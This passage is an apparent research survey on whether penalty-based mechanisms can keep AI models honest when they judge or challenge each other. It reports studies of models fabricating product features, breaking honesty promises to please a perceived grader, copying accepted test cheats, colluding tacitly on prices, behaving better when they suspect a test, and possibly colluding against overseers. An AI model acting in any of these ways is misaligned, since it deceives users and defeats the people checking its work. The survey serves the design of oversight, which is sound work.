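Several designs for awarding a prize, including Mihara's, end in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is best whatever the rival bids. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had language models bid in groups of three for items worth up to $49. Four older models bid below the item's value on average: Claude 3.5 Haiku by $0.50, Gemini 2.0 Flash by $1.60, GPT-4o by $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B by $5.30.

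The models wrote a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below the value in 60–68% of cases, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Asking these models to think about what their rivals would bid increased their average error by 76 cents.

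They did much better when the price rose in small steps and they only had to say whether to stay in. Their average shortfall was then between $0.10 and $1.20. Taking turns had not helped the students in Katok and colleagues' study, but those students had to predict later choices to make each of their own. In the rising auction, staying in is safe at any price below the item's value.

Newer models hardly needed this help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within 3 cents of the value on average. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules so that the winner paid a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. Sonnet 5 had often calculated the right bid for a different auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. The two GPT-5 models did not make this mistake.

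An error like this could give the prize to the wrong claimant. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to its owner and 60 to an impostor, and Mihara's entry fee is 5. With two bidders, an owner who followed the formula Sonnet 5 used would bid half her value, or 50. If the impostor entered and bid 60, he would win, pay 50 plus the fee, and gain 5. A judge should therefore test the exact wording of the rules on the models that will have to follow them.

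In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, the challenged claimant's last choice also requires no prediction, but angry people often chose the option that hurt both players. Models may do the same. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), multiple studies found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to maximise their own gain. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, cite other studies in which models behaved more like the self-interested players in economic theory. So the judge can't assume that a model will accept the offer after a challenge just because it has no feelings.

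### Foreseeing the rival's reply

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) measures how many steps ahead models can reason about an opponent. In one of its games, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra points. A player who ignores the opponent requests 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on, so a player's request shows how many steps ahead they reasoned.

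The researchers either told a model how many steps its opponent would take, from none to nine, or let it infer the number from 30 of the opponent's earlier moves. The table shows how often the model's move was exactly right, as a range across Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The earlier moves in these trials contained little randomness.

| Game | Model knows the opponent's depth | Model infers it from earlier moves |
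|---|---|---|
| Requesting points | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Demanding shares of a fixed sum | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in every row of the first column, usually because it calculated each reply correctly but stopped one step short. In the sale at 14 or 10, a buyer who stops one step short knows that he would accept the offer after a challenge, but doesn't realize that the seller will foresee this and challenge him, so he lies.

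The second column matters more for a judge, because nobody tells a claimant how its rival reasons. Models were more often right when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected of them, but Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 6% of trials. Earlier models also had trouble learning from an opponent's moves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against programs that followed fixed patterns. Against one program, people won about six more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about six more than they won. Against another, the models did better than people.

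A model may also predict its opponent well and still choose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple statistical tools to read from a model's internal state what it had inferred about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. Acting optimally on these inferences would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. But in at least one type of game, the prompt told the model to answer with only a single letter, which left little room to work out the consequences. Zhang and Sarkar's models wrote out their reasoning, and when they knew the opponent's depth, their moves nearly always matched their stated beliefs. A judge should probably let claimants reason at length before they answer.

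*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models in 38 games. In games of competition and coordination, the models behaved much alike and came close to the theoretical best play. They differed greatly in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know there are ten rounds, backward induction predicts that they will never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so there is no reason to cooperate then. Since both players will defect in the last round anyway, there is no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first.

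Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, since its written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. But he can't rule out that it doesn't reason backwards here. Either explanation is a problem for a judge who needs one model to challenge another. A model that values cooperation might leave a false report unchallenged to spare its rival the fine.

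Cooperation is evidence against backward induction only if the players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that overlooked this condition. The models played 15 rounds without being told how many there would be, so cooperating could have been rational. Affonso's prompts, by contrast, stated the number of rounds.

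The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Sonnet 5's trouble with the reworded auction is a reason not to assume this.

Designs that keep fines small by splitting a decision into many parts depend most on long chains of reasoning, so they would fail first if a model stopped reasoning early. The SR mechanism has only two stages and requires much less reasoning.

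The design in *Correlated equilibrium implementation* needs the least reasoning. Its claimants only have to shift towards messages that would have earned them more in earlier rounds. In a simulated trade, a buyer and a seller who did this reached the right outcome without knowing each other's preferences. But they learned by playing repeatedly, so a judge would have to run the same dispute many times and accept some wrong outcomes and real penalties while the claimants learned. The design also works only for monotonic goals.

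Repeated play would not fix Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the same way. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that AI agents approach a Nash equilibrium in most endlessly repeated games if they learn their opponents' strategies and gradually improve their replies. Experiments in which Qwen 3.5-27B played against itself agreed with the theory. But the proof covers only situations that arise during play, and if the claimants always agree, the situations that follow a challenge never arise.

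### Caring about the penalty

A model could reason perfectly and still not be deterred by a fine. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated online marketplace, where Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash acted as merchants and wrote their own product listings. When the models had to compete for sales, 63–80% of the features they added to a listing were ones the product did not have, even though they had been instructed to be honest.

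The marketplace cannot check the listings, but it receives complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's star rating, and therefore its sales, when complaints exceed the level an honest seller would attract. This penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote.

Fabrication fell sharply only when a drop in rating was followed by a note telling the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When merchants kept this lesson in memory, their fabrication rate was lower than that of merchants that faced no penalty and saw a neutral note at the same times. The difference was 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and 17 and 34 points for the other two.

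Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were protecting their sales, because those who lost nothing by lying kept lying. But those merchants never saw the note about ratings and sales. When a version of the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even when they lost nothing by lying. The wording may therefore explain much of the effect.

The result is discouraging for Solomonic mechanisms, because they need claimants to respond to the description of a penalty that they have never incurred and that nobody expects to impose. Even when the prompt warned merchants about the penalty, GPT-4.1-mini invented 48% of what it added under one kind of competitive pressure and Gemini-2.5-Flash invented 43%, compared with 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma. The warning worked better on the first two, which are closed models, but all four models are now old.

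Rewards in training may affect a model more deeply than a fine described in a prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

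| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the later version gave more weight to the grader's perceived preferences. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points. These figures don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise, because the versions tested had no safety training.

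This partly helps Bergemann and colleagues' theory, since a developer can steer a reward-seeking model by changing its rewards. But such a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, which may differ from the judge's announced rules. If it has learned that graders reward reports the judge accepts, announcing a fine will affect its reports only if it expects the grader to apply the fine. Højmark and colleagues also warn that such a model's behaviour may become unreliable when no grader is present. A released model usually receives no training reward for its part in a dispute, so a fine of 9 points may have no effect on what it reports.

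Models sometimes tell the truth for reasons unrelated to the incentives. Hoshino and colleagues had models take part in matching markets, such as those that match students with schools. The models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. But a matching method that always makes honesty the best policy did not always produce more honesty than one without this guarantee. If a model is honest by habit, the judge benefits, but he can't attribute the honesty to the mechanism or expect it to last when lying would benefit the model more.

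Every mechanism that relies on fines or prizes fails if the claimants don't care about them. In Kartik and colleagues' design, the claimant who acts as the honest reporter needs only a slight dislike of lying, but the other must still care about the fine. Mechanisms that use evidence the judge can check depend least on whether the claimants care about fines or prizes.

### What two models can know about each other

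A judge can give two models the same program and the same test results, and tell each that the other has them. This makes the material common knowledge, but not the conclusions the models draw from it. One model may notice a flaw that the other misses, and neither can be sure what the other has noticed.

Together, these doubts can deter a challenge. Suppose the buyer in the sale says "low", and the seller is still 95% sure that he knows the quality is high and 90% sure that he will choose the better option at the end. She then puts the chance that he will accept the offer at about 86%, above the 79% she needs to risk a challenge. If she were only 85% sure of each, her estimate would be below 75%, and she would not challenge the lie.

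Two copies of one model should be able to predict each other more easily than two different models can. Each can work out what it would do in the other's position, and copies that read the same file will usually reach the same conclusion. Each still needs to know that the other is a copy and what instructions it received, and a model's answers vary somewhat between runs. Copies also tend to miss the same flaws, so they may come close to common knowledge of each other's beliefs while both are wrong about the program.

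Nash equilibrium is defined by whether one claimant could gain by changing its report alone. But two copies of a model with identical instructions will usually change their reports together, so the equilibrium may be of little help to the judge in predicting what they will do.

Rivals from different developers are harder to predict. In Affonso's experiment, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's behavior is also a poor guide to how its successor will behave. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Skill also varies widely. In the chess ratings of *Game Arena* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236. Chess requires far more foresight than a three-move mechanism, but a model that knows only that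 it faces "another AI" has little basis for predicting whether its rival will challenge.

Such doubts do the most damage to Moore and Repullo's mechanism, as the fragility theorem showed. Mechanisms for monotonic goals can still work when the doubts are small, and Mihara's auction needs little shared knowledge.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that thinks the dispute is a test may not believe anyone will impose the penalty. In the sale, a buyer who lies about a high-quality item and expects a challenge gains 8 before paying the fine of 9. He prefers to tell the truth only if he thinks the fine is more than 89% likely to be imposed. A fine of 40 would lower this threshold to 20%, but it would also make an honest buyer more afraid of a wrongful challenge. The seller, in turn, has to guess whether he believes the fine is real.

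A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more honest than it is. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between the grader's preferences and users' preferences, and treated it as a test. One of them, gpt-5.5, then wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. A mechanism that works in an obvious experiment might therefore fail in a real dispute.

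### The missing experiment

Researchers could begin with the game that students played in Aghion and colleagues' experiment, because the human results are available for comparison. In that game, an item is worth 70 or 20, and the seller can challenge the buyer's report of its value. Language models could play thousands of rounds, with new wording and numbers so that they could not rely on published accounts of the game.

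The experiment should vary the assumptions separately:

- **Reasoning.** Each model predicts how likely a challenge is before it reports, so that the researchers can tell whether a lie came from a bad forecast or a bad choice.
- **Information.** Both models know the value in some rounds, and each sees a signal that is 95% accurate in others.
- **Opponent.** A model plays against a copy of itself or against a rival from another developer, and in some rounds it doesn't know which.
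- **Order of moves.** The models play both Moore and Repullo's version and the simultaneous (SR) one.

Describing the payoffs in a prompt would test only the models' reasoning, because the prompt also gives them their goal. To find out whether the penalty deters the models, researchers would have to train them with the payoffs as rewards, then test them on disputes about new facts. They could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards accepted reports and another that it rewards true ones. If only the second copy reported honestly, the model would be following its beliefs about the grader rather than the mechanism's rules.

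A more realistic version would replace the item with a computer program in which the researchers have sometimes planted a flaw. The buyer model's reward would depend on how well the program ran, so a sound program would be worth more to it. The judge would see only the two models' reports and choices. The researchers could then compare this judge's decisions with those of a judge who simply asked both models whether the program was sound. Without this comparison, a useless mechanism might look successful because the models were honest by habit.

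## Agreeing on a lie, and a judge who will not carry out the threat

A Solomonic mechanism can fail even when every claimant reasons perfectly. The designs so far assume that each claimant acts alone, and that the judge will enforce the announced rules even when the result is bad for everyone. But rival AI models might protect each other's lies, and a developer might cancel a penalty once it was due.

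### When both claimants gain from the lie

In the sale at 14 or 10, a buyer who falsely announces "low" saves 4 if the seller keeps quiet and loses 1 if she challenges him, so he would pay up to 5 for her silence. But she gains 5 by challenging, so she gives up the same amount if she stays silent. Their payoffs add up to 14 whether he tells the truth, gets away with the lie or accepts the offer after a challenge, so the lie creates no surplus for them to share.

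Now suppose that each of them also gains x from an unchallenged lie. Two AI models could be in this position if one writes programs and the other reviews them. They may compete for work, but if the company concludes that AI-written programs rarely have flaws, it may relax its checks on both. The buyer now gets 4 + x from an unchallenged lie, and the seller gets 10 + x. The size of x that makes the lie succeed depends on the deals they can make:

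| What the claimants can arrange | x needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the seller decides for herself | 5 |
| The buyer pays her if she stays silent | 0.5 |
| She binds herself in advance not to challenge | Anything above 0 |

Without payments, the seller gets 10 + x if she stays silent and 15 if she challenges, so silence is worthwhile once x reaches 5. With payments, an x of 0.5 is just enough. She then needs another 4.5 to stay silent, which the buyer can pay because he gets 4.5 from the lie and would get nothing from the truth. If she can commit in advance, her alternative to the lie is the 14 she would get from an honest buyer, so any positive x leaves a profit to divide.

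Larger fines help only up to a point. If the buyer's fine rose by 10 and the seller received it, x would have to be 15 without payments and 5.5 with them. A binding promise would still work at any positive x.

Repeated dealings can replace payments as a way to sustain mutual silence. Suppose two models swap roles after each dispute, x is 0.5, and a single challenge would end the silence for good. A seller who keeps quiet gives up 4.5 now, gains 4.5 in its next turn as buyer, loses 3.5 in its next turn as seller, and so on. The seller is better off keeping quiet if each dispute is more than about 84% likely to lead to another. If x were zero, it would never be better off keeping quiet, however long the models expected to go on.

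The mechanism therefore needs claimants with opposed interests on the very question the judge asks. Rivalry over other things is not enough.

### Rules designed with collusion in mind

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies how a judge should set rules for agents who hold private information but can talk to each other and may collude. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) extends the analysis to agents whose information is related. An organiser who doesn't know the agents' information offers them a side contract, which specifies what each should report and who pays whom. Laffont and Martimort prove that the judge loses nothing by using only rules under which the organiser gains nothing by offering a deal.

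The judge has an advantage because colluders must give something up to get honest information out of one another. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) summarises the results. The judge loses nothing by preventing collusion if the agents' information is unrelated, but loses something if it is correlated. When the correlation is almost perfect, the loss nearly disappears again, because the judge can cancel the project whenever the reports differ, and honest reports rarely differ.

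Solomon's claimants both know the facts, so they have nothing to hide from each other and the judge loses this advantage. Laffont and Martimort describe the results for such claimants as relatively negative. Baliga and Brusco (2000), in *Collusion, renegotiation and implementation*, are more optimistic about two claimants who divide a fixed stock of goods and can trade afterwards. The claimants will trade after any decision until neither can gain without the other losing, so no joint lie can benefit both. This result assumes that they cannot enforce payments tied to their reports. It also does not rule out collusion when an accepted lie leaves more for the two to share, as it does when x is positive.

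Che and Kim's own remedy is to make the colluders bear the consequences. Suppose a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the buyer pays 2/3 on average, but if the suppliers agree that one of them will ask for 1, the buyer pays 1. In Che and Kim's scheme, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must pay the lower bidder the sum it asked for to do the job. Inflated bids then only move money between the suppliers. The AI equivalent would be to charge both models for any harm a bad program did, if somebody could measure it.

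### Language models that keep prices high

The best evidence that language models can cooperate against a third party without an agreement comes from simulated markets. Two sellers both profit if prices stay high, but each could gain for a while by undercutting the other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly and instructed them to maximise profit over either a long or a short period.

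| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices further, and collusion failed only when there were five sellers.

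Choosing models from different developers is a less reliable remedy. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested small models from four developers in markets with four sellers and no communication. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion overall, although the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee set the models' reasoning to the lowest available level, so stronger models could behave differently. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that better prompts can also make collusion steadier, and that the effect carried over to new markets.

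In these markets x is large, because every seller benefits from high prices. The experiments therefore show that models can find a shared interest without discussing it, but they don't show that true rivals would spare each other.

### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Models can also come to tell the same lie by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed, and told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

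Among agents who saw a record of a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Fewer cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of those who saw one still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The agents did not need to agree on anything, and a teammate's cheating did not earn them more. But a judge who relies on a challenger model to expose another model's lies would still have a problem if the challenger had seen similar lies succeed. The timing of a warning mattered a great deal. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat that the system had already accepted.

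Separate sessions seem to help. Of the fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The choice of model mattered more, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. A judge should therefore show a challenger the disputed report but not reports that earlier judges accepted.

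### Whether capable models would stay rivals

Some people expect all such precautions to fail against sufficiently capable AI. The page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says, "If the AIs get smart enough to matter, they likely collude." It compares the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths whose factions are fighting each other. The children can reward informers with treasure from a chest, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

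Another part of the argument is that misaligned AIs would lose their last chance to control the future if they helped people build a superintelligence that shared human aims. They would therefore search especially hard for a way to cooperate with each other just before the work was finished. According to the page, models trained separately can already send each other secret messages.

Keppo and colleagues place more trust in keeping models apart, and recommend promoting a diversity of algorithms and restricting data sharing. In their account, a short-sighted seller cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival later for undercutting it, and a seller with little data cannot tell when a rival has done so. Short-sightedness and lack of data therefore both make it harder to keep prices high.

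Rewards for exposing a lie could help too, but they have a weakness that Zhao, Chen and Zhou call the verifier's dilemma in *It Takes Two* (2024). If the rewards work so well that nobody cheats, a verifier that puts effort into checking never finds anything, so it stops checking and reports success. One remedy is for the judge to plant flaws. If it plants them in 5% of programs, and checking a program takes effort worth 1 unit of reward, the reward for finding a flaw must be more than 20 units. Zhao and colleagues combine planted cases with scores that compare the verifiers' reports, and prove that their design can withstand some collusion among verifiers.

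In terms of the sale, the pessimists expect x to exceed any reward people could offer, and they doubt that people would still control the rewards. If they are right, no mechanism of this kind will work. But they don't show when this will happen, and models with different aims would still have to agree on how to divide the gains and trust each other to keep the bargain. For models that cannot seize the rewards, separation seems worthwhile, but Lee's results suggest that using two developers instead of one is not enough.

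### When nobody wants to carry out the penalty

A mechanism often deters lies with the threat of a wasteful penalty. Once the penalty is due, everyone may prefer to cancel it, and a claimant who expects this has less to fear from lying. Economists call this change of plan *renegotiation*.

In the sale, suppose quality is high, the buyer has lied, and the seller has challenged him. If he refuses to buy at 6, a coin toss may leave the item with her, although it is worth nothing to her and 14 to him. They can still make a deal, and if they split the gain equally, he buys it for 7. Refusing therefore gets him the item free half the time and for 7 the other half, an average gain of 10.5, while accepting gains him only 8. If quality is low, he also gains more by refusing, 7.5 rather than 4. Because he refuses either way, his answer no longer reveals the quality, so the seller doesn't challenge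 and he can always announce "low".

Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, worked out what a judge can achieve when claimants foresee such deals. Renegotiation can destroy the preference reversal, as it does here, or make the penalty ineffective. They conclude that losing the penalty is usually the more serious problem. In the sale, the judge can restore the reversal by cutting the offer to 3 and raising the fine to 12. The buyer then prefers to accept if quality is high (11 against 10.5) and to refuse if it is low (7.5 against 7). But this relies on a third party to take the fines when the buyer refuses.

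Without a third party, the seller has to receive whatever the buyer pays, because the two would cancel any agreement to throw money away. Suppose the seller can spend 3 to raise the item's value from 10 to 14. If they bargain without a contract, the price rises only from 5 to 7, which doesn't cover the 3 she would spend, so she doesn't invest. Maskin and Moore prove that no contract between two people who are indifferent to risk can give her more than half of the increase in value.

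A third party solves this problem in their example. The seller announces the quality. If she announces "low", the price is 10. If she announces "high", the buyer can pay 14 or challenge her by paying the third party 8 and then bargaining with her over the item.

- If quality is high, a challenge would leave him with 7 − 8 = −1, so he pays 14 and ends at 0.
- If quality is low, paying 14 would leave him with −4 and a challenge with 5 − 8 = −3, so he challenges. The seller then gets 5 instead of the 10 she would have got by telling the truth.

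She therefore reports honestly, and the investment earns her 4. But the third party could make a secret deal with the buyer. If it returned 4 of the 8 to him, he could challenge a true report of "high" and end up with 3 instead of 0, while the third party kept 4. Maskin and Moore acknowledge this problem but do not address it. Baliga and Brusco show that a third party can still be useful if such deals are not legally enforceable.

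If the claimants dislike risk, the judge can also prevent renegotiation by punishing them with a random payment that a machine draws before they have time to bargain. Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this is practical, and about whether rational people could commit not to renegotiate. Gans and Holden's blockchain contract also acts before the parties can bargain, by destroying disputed money automatically.

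### Penalties a developer could credibly impose

In a dispute between AI models, the developer may be both the judge and the one who bears the waste. If it threatens to scrap a program whenever two models disagree about it, it may change its mind once it has a valuable program and two conflicting reports. The threats it is likely to carry out are those that cost it little:

| Penalty | Cost to the developer | When the threat is credible |
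|---|---|---|
| A lower reward in training | Very little | While the model is still in training |
| Less work or a lower rating | The difference between this model and the next best | When another model can do the work |
| Scrapping the disputed program | The value of the program | When the program is cheap to replace |
| Retiring the model | The cost of replacing it | When the developer already has a better one |

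Even a lower reward in training can do harm. If the mechanism wrongly penalises honest models, they will learn to stop reporting flaws, and a developer who notices this will want to cancel the penalties.

After training, a small automatic penalty is more believable than a drastic one. Yang and colleagues designed a ratings penalty that follows a fixed formula. For the same excess of complaints, the penalty is 4.6 times as large at the top of the rating scale as at the bottom, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. A merchant's rating recovers over time, and the platform has little reason to waive the penalty, since buyers can go to other merchants. A developer with only one model capable of the work has no alternative, and a model that knows this has less reason to believe the threat.
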